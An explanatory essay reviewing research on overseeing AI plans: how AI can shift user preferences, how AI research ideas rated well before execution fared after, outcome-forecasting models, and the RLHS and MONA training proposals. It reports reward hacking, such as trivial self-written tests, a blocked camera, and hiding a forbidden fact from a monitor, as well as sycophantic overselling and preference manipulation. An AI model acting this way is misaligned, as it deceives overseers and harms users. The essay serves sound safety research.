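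Relying on Bob's initial preferences protects him here only because he starts in his natural state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep showing him the theories to stop him from changing back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user, Charlie, wants while he still endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

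Making the AI less far-sighted helps in Bob's case. If it plans only one action ahead, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 by his current preferences, and if it plans two ahead, doing so breaks even. But Carroll and colleagues find that a short horizon can create other incentives to influence people, so shortening the horizon is only a partial solution.

They compare eight criteria. Some reward undesirable influence, and others are so cautious that in many situations the AI may do nothing. One of their own proposals allows influence only when it is unambiguously desirable, meaning roughly that every version of the person would prefer it to inaction. This prevents the AI from converting Bob. It also prevents the AI from giving the converted Bob what he asks for, because his natural self would object.

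The same caution would block many good plans. Suppose the AI instead persuades Bob to go swimming early in the morning. He hates the idea at first and values it at −100, but once he is a swimmer he values it at +100. He loses the habit whenever the AI stops encouraging him. The numbers are the same as in the conspiracy theory case, so every criterion gives the same result, but most people would want the AI to behave differently in the two cases. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that changing the story can make the influence seem desirable without changing the mathematics.

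Some people would be dissatisfied with either choice. In another of their examples, adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he became one. By his initial preferences, an AI should motivate him to pursue poetry, but he would then regret it. If the AI leaves him alone, he will go on wishing he were a poet. Waiting for his later judgment doesn't help, because whichever life he has, he will prefer the other.

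Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single criterion can settle such cases, but they are cautiously optimistic that AI assistants could learn to make acceptable trade-offs. People often help friends whose preferences change, even with no theory of how to do it. A friend can do this partly because they know why swimming is good for Bob and conspiracy theories are not, and they don't learn this from how much he enjoys either one afterwards.

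## AI plans judged before and after they were carried out

An AI system can write a research plan in minutes, but testing it may take a person weeks. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compares experts' ratings of such plans before and after paid researchers carried them out.

The ideas came from an earlier study by the same Stanford group, in which experts rated proposals without knowing who had written them. Some proposals came from human researchers and the rest from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic. All described new ways to prompt language models, for example to reduce social bias or factual errors.

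For the new study, 43 researchers named topics they were willing to work on, and Si and colleagues randomly assigned each of them an idea from those topics. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 received an AI idea, without being told which. They could change details such as the test data but not the proposed method. Each researcher spent 103 hours on average and then wrote a four-page paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

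| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the ideas were carried out, reviewers used the effectiveness score to predict how well each method would work. Afterward, they used it to rate the results, with 3 meaning mostly no better than existing methods and 5 meaning mixed results. The average AI idea then scored between 3 and 5. An overall score of 4 meant that a major conference should reject the paper, so reviewers rated the human ideas poorly too.

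AI ideas scored higher than human ideas on all four measures before they were carried out and lower on all four afterward. The final difference could easily be due to chance when each idea counts once. It looks more reliable when each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence. There is stronger evidence that scores fell more for AI ideas than for human ideas. On effectiveness, AI ideas fell by 1.88 points and human ideas by 0.05, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

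About two thirds of the 58 reviewers had not rated proposals in the earlier study, and they may have been harsher than the original group. But harsher reviewers should have marked down both AI and human ideas, and human ideas kept their scores on everything except the overall rating. Researchers also spent less time on the AI ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for human ideas, but reviewers found the two sets of projects equally faithful to the original proposals and the code equally good. The optimizer's curse is not a simple explanation for the AI ideas' lower scores after execution either, because Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random instead of picking the highest rated.

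Within each group, the early ratings poorly predicted which ideas would do well. The correlation between effectiveness scores before and after was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. For excitement it was −0.32 among AI ideas, so proposals rated as more exciting tended to get lower excitement scores as papers. With only 24 ideas, these figures are very imprecise, and a measured correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. Disagreement among reviewers would also weaken the correlation, even if the average expert could predict results fairly well.

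### What the reviewers had missed

Si and colleagues read the reviewers' comments to find out why the scores had changed. When reading the proposals, many reviewers had assumed that the method would succeed. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". After the work was done, almost all of them discussed the results. They also noticed missing comparisons with existing methods, unsuitable measures and heavy computing requirements, which hardly anyone had mentioned at the proposal stage.

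A careful reader could have found some of these problems in the description. One AI proposal relied on data that did not exist. Another, on adapting answers to different cultures, called for native speakers and cultural experts to rate the results, which was a major reason reviewers found it exciting. The researcher who carried it out replaced these people with an AI judge to save time and money, and a reviewer then complained that nobody had checked the results by hand. Six AI ideas and no human ideas lost a human evaluation in this way. Leaving out those six did not change the main findings.

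Reviewers have a harder time telling in advance whether a new method will work. They can't be blamed for failing to predict an experiment's result, though they could have given lower scores to reflect their doubt.

The fall in novelty scores is odd, because trying an idea does not make it less original. Experts who review a finished paper may search harder for similar work, or outcome bias may make a failed idea look less original. Human ideas, whose results were about as good as reviewers had predicted, kept their novelty scores. The study was not designed to separate these explanations.

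### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the Stanford experiment with newer models proposing the ideas and human researchers carrying them out. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each proposed 50 ideas for each of two problems, then wrote the code and ran the experiments themselves.

One problem was to train a small model to solve mathematics questions. The standard method reached 48.0% accuracy, and the best of Sonnet's 50 ideas reached 60.4%. When the models could learn from earlier results over several rounds, their best idea reached 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% achieved by the best student in a Stanford graduate course. The other problem was to train a language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The models' ideas cut the time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, compared with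 a human record of under 2.1 minutes.

These are the best results from many attempts, and no experts rated the ideas beforehand, so they do not show whether the gap between first impressions and results has narrowed. They do show that a plan's outcome depends on who carries it out, which a reviewer who reads only the idea cannot take into account. On the mathematics problem, 84% of Sonnet's ideas produced a valid result when Sonnet wrote the code, but only 42% did when GPT-5 wrote it.

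Experts may also have become harder to impress. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 proposals from research published up to 2025, and compared them with papers that human researchers published in 2026. In a blind review, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. In the early ratings at Stanford, by contrast, experts had expected the AI ideas to work better than the human ones.

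The comparison favours the human ideas, because ideas in published papers have usually survived some experiments already, whereas nobody carried out the AI proposals. The models also included fast, cheap ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the strongest models might do better.

Rewriting a proposal can make it more appealing without making it more likely to work. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, tested 26 pairs, each with an idea that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite of it. A judge who read only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and access to related literature did not prevent this. Nobody tried the rewrites, so some may have been better.

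In Zhang's *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026), a small language model revised its own ideas, and their average score from an AI judge rose from 3.9 to 6.4. Zhang acknowledges that such scores cannot substitute for carrying out the ideas. If revision improves the description more than the idea, it will widen the gap that Si, Hashimoto and Yang found.

### Sound plans and plausible ones

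The Stanford reviewers were experts judging untried methods. People might do better with everyday plans, where they know what a good result looks like. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI model. For each of six tasks, the agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers chose three tasks with flawed plans and three with sound ones.

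Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the agent as it worked, and some could do both. The table shows the results for the 63 people who could do neither.

| Task | Researchers' grade of the plan | People who trusted the plan | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Paying off a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Booking a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
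| Changing an alarm | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Booking return flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of participants trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a sound one, so their trust was almost unrelated to the plan's quality. The currency plan put both exchanges into a single step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed an exchange. Participants had learned about the one-action limit in a tutorial, but most did not apply it.

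The grades did not reliably predict success either. The credit card plan usually worked despite its flaws, so the people who trusted it were mostly right about the outcome. The trip plan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Even a careful reader of the plan could not have caught this mistake, because the agent made it later.

Seeing the agent work corrected some of this misplaced trust. About 52% still trusted the outcome of the currency task, down from 89% who had trusted the plan. For the trip, around 60% trusted a wrong result. People can therefore endorse a failure even after seeing the result, at least if they don't compare it carefully with what they asked for.

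Letting people edit the plans did more harm than good on average. Editing slightly improved the flawed currency plan, and success on that task rose from 0% to about 10%. But it made all three sound plans worse, and success on the alarm task fell from 95% to 75% among people who could edit the plan but not correct the agent later. Editors also reported more mental effort and less confidence in the plan.

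Correcting the agent during the work was more useful, at least for the trip, where the success rate rose from 6% to 23%. By then, people could look at an itinerary instead of a plan step about choosing one. Across all six tasks, however, the agent succeeded 54% of the time without help and 56% when people could intervene both before and during the work, a difference that could be due to chance.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is far behind current agents, which would complete most of these tasks without trouble. Their rarer mistakes could be harder for people to spot, but this experiment did not test that. Participants also had little at stake, since they earned an extra 5 pence for each good plan or correct result and lost no money on a bad exchange. All three flawed plans involved money or a repair, so He and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of a flaw from the effect of the task.

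### Asking an AI to predict the result

An AI might be able to predict whether a plan will work when people cannot tell from its description. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing research ideas from published papers, removed the results, and asked which idea had performed better. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. Every test pair included an idea published after the model's training data ended, so the comparison could not have appeared in that data.

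On 45 pairs about language models, the system was right 64.4% of the time. Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts, five for each topic, and the majority view among the five was right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. The difference is only seven pairs, so its size is uncertain. Counting only the most accurate expert on each topic gives 60.0%, but this overstates the experts' accuracy because Wen and colleagues identified the best ones from the same answers.

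The system reached 77% accuracy on the full set of 1,585 pairs. Models without the special training did no better than guessing, even when they could search the literature. A system could do well by always picking the newer idea, since papers usually report that their own method performs better. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found similar accuracy on pairs where the older idea had performed better.

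Published papers seldom include ideas that fail completely, so Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, apparently the ones in the Stanford execution study. The system predicted whether each new idea would beat an existing method, and it was right in 21 cases (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. It would also help to know how often the new ideas lost, because always predicting failure might have been just as accurate.

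Luo and colleagues had earlier reported that language models surpass experts at predicting neuroscience results. The task was to tell a paper's real summary from a copy with altered results. Wen and colleagues consider this much easier than choosing between two plans, and point out that even a small model could get more than 80% right after some training.

Small models can learn the harder task too. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, trained one on about 10,600 pairs of ideas from language research. It was right on 77.1% of pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. Each model saw every pair in both orders and had to pick the right idea both times, so random guessing would score 25%. On other subjects, such as speech synthesis and the properties of molecules, the trained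 model's score fell to 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5's.

A model's stated reasons for a forecast may do little to help an overseer. Mule and colleagues trained some models to explain their choices. One came to justify its choices by saying that an idea was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates. It was still right 71% of the time, so an overseer would have had to rely on its record and ignore its explanations.

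A forecaster with this accuracy can help decide which of two ideas to try first, but it falls short of the 90% certainty needed to approve a plan whose possible harm is nine times its benefit. Wen and colleagues also suggest using their system to train models that generate ideas. That would train those models to produce ideas the forecaster overrates, and its accuracy on ordinary published ideas is weak evidence of its accuracy on these.

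### Choosing experiments one at a time

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments, using the result of each to decide what to try next, on eight problems in AI research, such as choosing training data. The model under test described each experiment, and a separate AI agent wrote the code, ran it and reported the result, so a model could not do well just by being a better programmer. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, 24 in all.

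Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each problem, so it would typically need about 10 hours of computing to reach a score that took the human expert 23. The true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37, because results varied widely between problems and Opus 5.5 attempted only seven of the eight and refused the other. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for a human expert.

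This does not mean that Opus 5.5 could predict the results. It received the score of each experiment before designing the next one, so a wrong guess usually wasted only some computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn tested prediction separately by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and the results of earlier experiments in the same attempt.

Suppose scores typically change by 10 points from one experiment to the next. A forecaster who always repeated the last score would miss by about 6 points. Random variation in training and scoring makes an average error below about 2 points impossible. The best models missed by roughly 4, about halfway between the two. Jaffe and Sherburn extrapolate that models will close 90% of that gap by late 2030, assuming forecasting keeps improving at its recent pace. They did not ask human experts to make the same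 predictions.

Writing down forecasts may still help a model choose. One version of Claude Opus 5.0, which had to keep thinking while its experiments ran, often recorded numerical predictions and the conditions for stopping an experiment early. It used computing time about 1.4 times as efficiently as the ordinary version, but the difference could be due to chance, and the extra thinking may have helped in other ways.

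Human experts were still better than Claude Fable 5.1 at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied when nothing important had changed, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check, so it could mistake luck for a good idea even after seeing the result.

The models also benefited from a quick and reliable score, which most plans outside the laboratory lack. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so the models had to devise their own measures of progress. Opus 5.0 had been slightly more efficient than the best experts on these problems, but its efficiency fell by about half. With so few problems, chance could explain the drop. The experts could see their scores and might also have done worse without them.

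## Training AI on judgments made before or after the outcome

Developers who train an AI on human ratings can collect them before or after the raters find out what the AI's advice or actions led to. Foresight feedback depends on the rater's own prediction of the consequences, while hindsight feedback is given after the rater has seen real or simulated consequences.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that foresight feedback, which raters give before seeing the outcome, teaches an AI to oversell its advice. They argue that raters should see what the advice leads to before rating it. Farquhar and colleagues, however, argue that very capable systems should learn from foresight feedback, because an AI that learns from consequences may find ways to produce consequences that only look good.

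### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues study AI advisers, whose usefulness depends on what people do with the advice. In one of their examples, a customer wants the cheapest television that can play 3D films. The customer sees the prices of three sets, and a shopping chatbot also sees their features. Two of the sets, at $1,807 and $1,475, can play 3D films. The chatbot has no information on whether the third, at $953, can. A chatbot trained on ratings given right after the conversation told the customer that all three could play 3D films and that the $953 set was the cheapest. A chatbot trained on hindsight feedback said the third set's 3D capability was not specified and recommended the $1,475 set.

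The first chatbot's answer is more pleasing to hear, and Liang and colleagues explain why training rewards it by defining two values. The foresight value of a conversation is the benefit the person expects, given what they believe afterwards. The hindsight value is the benefit that a separate model of the world predicts, without having seen the conversation. In simplified notation:

foresight value = sum of b(s) × U(s) over all possible states of the world s

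hindsight value = sum of w(s) × U(s) over the same states

Here U(s) is the total benefit the person can expect if s is the true state, given how they will act. The person assigns s a probability of b(s) after the conversation, and the world model assigns it a probability of w(s).

Suppose the customer gains 1 from a set that plays 3D films and loses 1 from a set that doesn't, and the world model gives the $953 set a 20% chance of playing them. If the chatbot persuades her that the chance is 95%, buying it has a foresight value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. The hindsight value is based on the world model's 20%, so it is 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60 whatever the chatbot says. The chatbot can therefore raise the foresight value by changing her beliefs, but it can raise the hindsight value only if it changes what she buys. The world model's estimate may be wrong, but the chatbot can't make the error worse by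 what it tells her.

The simulation also has to run long enough to include the consequences that matter. Liang and colleagues show that if it stops after N steps, the comparison between two courses of action can be off by at most

γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ again sets how much later rewards count. If each step is worth between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the total can't exceed 100. Stopping after 100 steps could still hide a difference of 36, while stopping after 500 could hide only 0.65. A rater who sees the first month of a ten-year plan is in the first position or worse.

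### The shopping experiments

Liang and colleagues got all their training feedback from Llama 3.1 70B, a large language model from Meta, rather than from people. The model played the customers, compared pairs of chatbot conversations and simulated what happened after each purchase. The researchers used 10,000 of its comparisons to train smaller Llama models as shopping assistants. They call the version of this training that includes simulated consequences reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS.

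Each shopping trip's score measured how well the customer did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

With ordinary feedback, one model's simulated customers became almost perfectly satisfied, at 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their average shopping score was −0.71, worse than if they had left without buying anything. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was only 0.41, but the shopping score rose to 0.18. The shopping score was still 0.12 when the small shopping assistant itself simulated the consequences instead of the large model.

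Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Each person used one chatbot in one scenario, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Chatbot trained on ordinary feedback | Chatbot trained with RLHS |
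|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average shopping score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People's first ratings of the chatbots were almost identical, even though one chatbot served them much worse. For the chatbot trained on ordinary feedback, these ratings were not reliably related to people's shopping scores.

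The sample of 200 people makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because they read pre-generated chatbot answers for only ten scenarios, and other scenarios might have shown a larger or smaller difference. The simulated tests on 1,200 cases showed the same pattern. Nobody spent their own money, and the researchers assigned each person a feature to want.

Shopping is also an easy case for hindsight feedback because the outcome is a single fact that the buyer learns immediately and can hardly misread. The simulated results of a business plan require much more interpretation.

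The large model was a reasonable stand-in for people in this setting. When Liang and colleagues showed ten scenarios from the training data to 30 people each, the majority preferred the same chatbot as the model in all ten. But a model that matched the majority only 75% of the time would match it in all ten about 6% of the time. As they describe the check, people also compared conversations, not simulated outcomes.

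Judgments made after the outcome can still miss bad advice. In one case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and a chatbot trained with RLHS had information on two models with them, one for $950 and one for $770. It mentioned only the $950 model and said it was the only suitable choice, and the customer bought it. A buyer in this position learns that the racks are adjustable and has no reason to complain, although the $770 model would have been just as good. In this version of RLHS, which the researchers call partial hindsight, customers learn nothing about the products they didn't buy, so, like the voters who never try a reform, they can judge only what they chose.

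### Rewarding each step by itself

Farquhar and colleagues worry about failures that build up over several steps. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters a user. In multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy earns a high reward through two or more steps, all of them necessary, as when an agent disables a sensor so that it can cheat later. The researchers consider the multi-step kind more dangerous because a long series of actions gives an agent more ways to mislead people and can take it into situations that nobody knows how to judge.

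Their method, MONA, stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent also counts the later rewards that a step makes possible, but a MONA agent learns to maximise only

rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward for that step and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer sees the point of each step. This turns Christiano's approval-directed agents into a training method.

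Suppose disabling a sensor earns no reward now but makes it possible to earn 10 at the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, ordinary training credits the first step with 9. Under MONA, the step earns only the overseer's approval. If the overseer finds the step odd and gives it 1, but gives 3 to a normal step towards the goal, training favours the normal step. The overseer doesn't need to realise that disabling the sensor would allow cheating.

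Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this claim using a diagram of what influences what during training. Unlike an ordinary agent, a MONA agent choosing an action cannot gain by controlling later situations or rewards. It can gain by controlling its present situation, its immediate reward and the approval it receives, so it still has a reason to mislead the overseer about the present step. The proof also covers only what the training rewards, and an AI that has acquired a goal in some other way might still pursue it over many steps.

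### Easy tests and a blocked camera

In their first experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved programming problems in two steps, first writing ten tests for a program and then writing the program. A second model rated whether the tests were correct but was not asked to check whether they covered the whole problem. The reward for the program was the share of the first model's tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length.

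With ordinary training, the agent learned to write tests that almost any program would pass. For a problem about sorting a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, each checking that the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 came out unchanged. Its program returned whatever list it received, so it passed all ten tests without sorting anything.

Farquhar and colleagues gave the MONA agent the same ratings, but the reward for the program no longer affected how it learned to write tests. The agent earned a lower measured reward, yet its programs did better on thorough tests that it never saw. The pattern held across ten runs of each method.

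The result depended partly on the model that rated the tests. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan pointed out to Lindner, a co-author of MONA, that a trivial test is correct, so a rater that scored only correctness would have no reason to mark it down. Lindner agreed that nothing would then have pushed the agent away from trivial tests, though he thought the agent would still have had no particular tendency to write them. He suspected that the rating model also slightly favoured thorough tests, which in his view makes it a realistic stand-in for a person who can't judge tests well but finds ten identical ones strange.

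MONA did not remove every way to cheat. The agent could still, in a single step, write a program that contained the expected answer to each of its tests, but the penalty for length outweighed any benefit. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such single-step hacks are usually easier to notice and prevent than multi-step ones, but developers still have to look for them and prevent them.

A simpler experiment made it possible to study longer plans. An agent moves around a small grid and is supposed to push only one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box falling in. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first. An agent that followed the intended plan in 6 steps would earn 0.94, while one that cheated in 15 steps would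 earn 1.85.

Here the approval was calculated from how well an honest agent would do from each position. Blocking the camera doesn't help an honest agent, so it earned no extra approval. An agent that learned to maximise one step at a time pushed in a single box, as intended. As Farquhar and colleagues let the agent consider more future steps, it began to block the camera.

They also added random errors to the approval. The agent then had to look further ahead to complete the task, so it was both competent and honest in a narrower range of settings. Lindner told Filan that the range was still fairly wide, about 5 to 15 steps, and that the errors did less harm than he had expected. But he thought an overseer who always made the same kind of mistake could be a bigger problem, since random errors are unlikely to favour the same hack every time.

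In another version, the agent had learned to block the camera before MONA training began, and the training removed the habit. So MONA doesn't work only by keeping an agent from discovering a hack.

### Six ways to build approval

MONA's safety depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues describe six possible sources, ordered roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of the approval | Main drawback |
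|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how much the action would help if they finished the task themselves | The agent can't learn a plan that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| The overseer predicts how much the action would help if the agent finished the task | The agent may make an action look more useful than it is |
| A better forecaster, such as a prediction market or a research team, makes the prediction | The forecaster may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
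| The overseer finishes the task in a simulator, and the result sets the approval | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack without realising it |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator, and the result sets the approval | Training rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in the real world, and the result sets the approval | This is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

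For designs further down the table, approval depends more on results and less on whether anyone understands the plan, and the agent can usually earn more reward, including by hacking. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second design to be best in many cases, because evaluating a plan is easier than making one. They used it in their main experiments with language models.

With a prediction market, approval can easily come to depend on results that nobody understands. In the blog post that introduced MONA, Farquhar and colleagues listed prediction markets among the acceptable sources of approval. A reader objected that traders might correctly bet that a plan would score well without knowing why. One author agreed that it is then no longer accurate to say that individual people understand the strategy.

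RLHS comes closest to the fourth design. A simulated customer finishes the task by acting on the chatbot's advice, and a world model supplies the result.

Farquhar and colleagues tested something similar with an agent that handled loan applications. It summarised each application and then made a decision from the summary. It was not supposed to use a certain fact about the applicants, although using it raised the reward. With ordinary training, but not with MONA, the agent learned to pass the fact through the summary in a way that a monitoring model didn't catch.

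The researchers then had a fixed model make a decision from each summary, and used the result of that decision as the approval instead of rating the summary itself. The agent again learned to pass on the forbidden fact, this time by influencing the fixed model. The agent was still maximising one step at a time, so the short horizon alone had not made it safe.

The loan experiment is a warning about RLHS, but it did not test RLHS, because the approval was an automatic score and no person looked at what had happened. A person who saw only that the decision had been correct would probably also have approved.

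### Where the two proposals conflict

Farquhar and colleagues describe RLHS as a remedy for sycophancy, which is single-step reward hacking. But they argue that hindsight feedback creates an incentive for multi-step hacking. They would keep foresight feedback and address single-step hacking with other methods, such as AI assistants that help people evaluate work they couldn't judge alone. They acknowledge that MONA by itself does not address sycophancy.

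*RLHS* does not discuss MONA, but its experiments suggest a reply. Lindner told Filan that ordinary RLHF is already a kind of MONA, because it usually rewards one answer at a time based on what a person thinks of it. The shopping chatbot with a regret rate of 0.64 therefore shows what foresight feedback can do when no other method catches the overselling. A defender of RLHS can fairly ask for evidence that other methods would have caught it.

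A made-up choice between four business plans shows what each side is worried about.

| Plan | Rating based on the description | Rating based on the result shown | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and easy to follow | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Oversold | 9 | 2 | 2 |
| Rigged, so that losses never appear in the accounts | 4 | 9 | −5 |
| Brilliant, but nobody understands why | 3 | 10 | 10 |

Foresight feedback selects the oversold plan, while hindsight feedback selects the brilliant plan if the AI can find one and the rigged plan otherwise. A rater who sees healthy accounts cannot tell whether the brilliant plan or the rigged plan produced them.

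Suppose other methods expose the oversold plan, so that foresight feedback leads to the sound plan, worth 6. Suppose also that the plan hindsight feedback selects is brilliant with probability q and otherwise rigged. Its average value is

10q − 5(1 − q) = 15q − 5

This is more than 6 only if q is above 73%. If nothing exposes the oversold plan, hindsight feedback only needs a value above 2, which it has when q is above 47%. So the case for foresight feedback is much weaker without a separate defence against overselling.

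Liang and colleagues expect RLHS to work better as AI improves, because more capable models will simulate consequences more accurately. Farquhar and colleagues expect feedback based on outcomes to become more dangerous, because more capable agents will find more ways to produce outcomes that look good. Both could be right, since an accurate simulation of the rigged plan would show healthy accounts. The simulation helps only if it also shows the losses missing from those accounts and the rater notices them.

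The disagreement is smaller for present systems. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on these systems because people can still detect and correct most reward hacking before it does much harm. They recommend trying more monitoring first. Their argument for MONA is about systems whose reward hacking people could no longer recognise.

They don't reject every use of consequences either. In the comments on their blog post, Rohin Shah, another of the authors, recommended letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action. An overseer who mistakenly approved a click on a restaurant's menu link would then see that the booking page hadn't opened. A developer could perhaps combine the proposals by showing raters consequences that arrive quickly and are easy to check, such as whether a television plays 3D films, and relying on foresight for the rest,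 though neither group tested this.

How much an agent does between ratings would matter a lot in such a combination. Lindner suggested that a developer might let an agent work for an hour and rate its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and rating the final result. He would choose the longest step in which the agent could not cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. Longer steps let the agent discover better strategies, but they also give it more opportunities for hacking within a step, which MONA doesn't prevent.

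Showing overseers a plan's simulated consequences beforehand gives some protection against an AI that changes the people who rate it, like the one that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Filan imagined an AI that designs a chemical which makes its overseer feel good and approve of everything. Lindner replied that an overseer who saw a simulation of this would probably be suspicious, whereas one who had already taken the chemical might not be. But Lindner also thought that rating the output of a perfect simulator would bring back the incentives MONA is meant to remove.

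### When the overseer imagines the future badly

Foresight feedback can also reward a long-term hack. Filan raised an objection from the AI researcher Richard Ngo that a person who approves of an action is often approving of an imagined future. If an AI writes the first paragraph of a book, the overseer might picture the finished book selling well without noticing that it would sell well because it was skilful propaganda. The AI is then rewarded for starting a plan that the overseer would reject if they understood it.

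Filan concluded that an overseer can be safe with very little foresight or a lot of it. An overseer who has no idea that an odd step will lead to a high reward has no reason to approve it, and one who foresees both the reward and the objectionable way of getting it will refuse. The problem arises when the overseer can foresee the success but not how it comes about. For example, they might correctly predict that a new company structure will raise profits without realising that it works by hiding fraud.

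Lindner accepted that such cases are possible but thought they would be rare when a person imagines the consequences. He considered them more likely with a prediction market, because some traders might know how the success would come about while others could just follow the price. The same could happen to an overseer who relies on an AI's forecast that a plan will succeed. The forecasting models described earlier were better at picking successful research ideas than at explaining their choices, so an overseer who trusted them would be in this position.

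A harmful plan can also happen to begin with a step that looks good. Farquhar and colleagues use a small example to show that looking less far ahead does not always mean getting less reward. Lindner, speaking from memory, gave the rewards as 1, −10 and 100 on one path and −1, 10 and −100 on another, which match the totals in the paper.

| Steps taken into account | First path | Second path | Agent's choice |
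|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | First |
| 2 | −9 | 9 | Second |
| 3 | 91 | −91 | First |

An agent that looks one step ahead can find the most rewarding path by luck, even when one that looks two steps ahead misses it. If that path were a hack, the one-step agent would find the hack by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim only that an agent is much less likely to find a multi-step hack by accident than by searching for it, not that MONA rules out such hacks.

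### What an overseer could not have foreseen

MONA may also prevent an agent from learning good plans that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues think that AlphaGo's 37th move would have been difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because human experts did not foresee its value. Like Christiano's proposal, MONA avoids some outcomes that people would later regret but also loses some that they would later accept.

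Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted that the 37th move was a good example. He said that Lee Sedol thought hard about the move when he saw it, and that the commentators found it unusual but not foolish. He thought a panel of top players might have approved the move after debating it. He considered AI's new opening moves better examples, because people often see their value only after following the game about ten moves further. Lindner agreed that a team of experts might have recognised the 37th move as good, but said they would not have thought of it themselves.

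How much MONA reduces performance therefore depends on how much better people are at judging plans than at making them. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly measures how well an expert would do after each action, a MONA agent will do at least as well as the expert, because at every step it can pick a better action than the expert would have picked. The proof doesn't show how much better the agent will do.

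Filan proposed measuring the gain by training a Go program on the judgments of another program that plays like a strong amateur, and seeing how far the trained program surpasses the amateur-level one. The result would be less informative about tasks in which nobody can tell whether the agent has won.

Lindner is optimistic about research because he often recognises a good proposal that he would not have thought of. But in the Stanford study of AI research ideas, experts' early ratings hardly predicted which ideas would do well. If Lindner's judgments predict success just as poorly, an agent that learned from them might become better at writing exciting proposals than at finding ideas that work.

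### Tests from 2026

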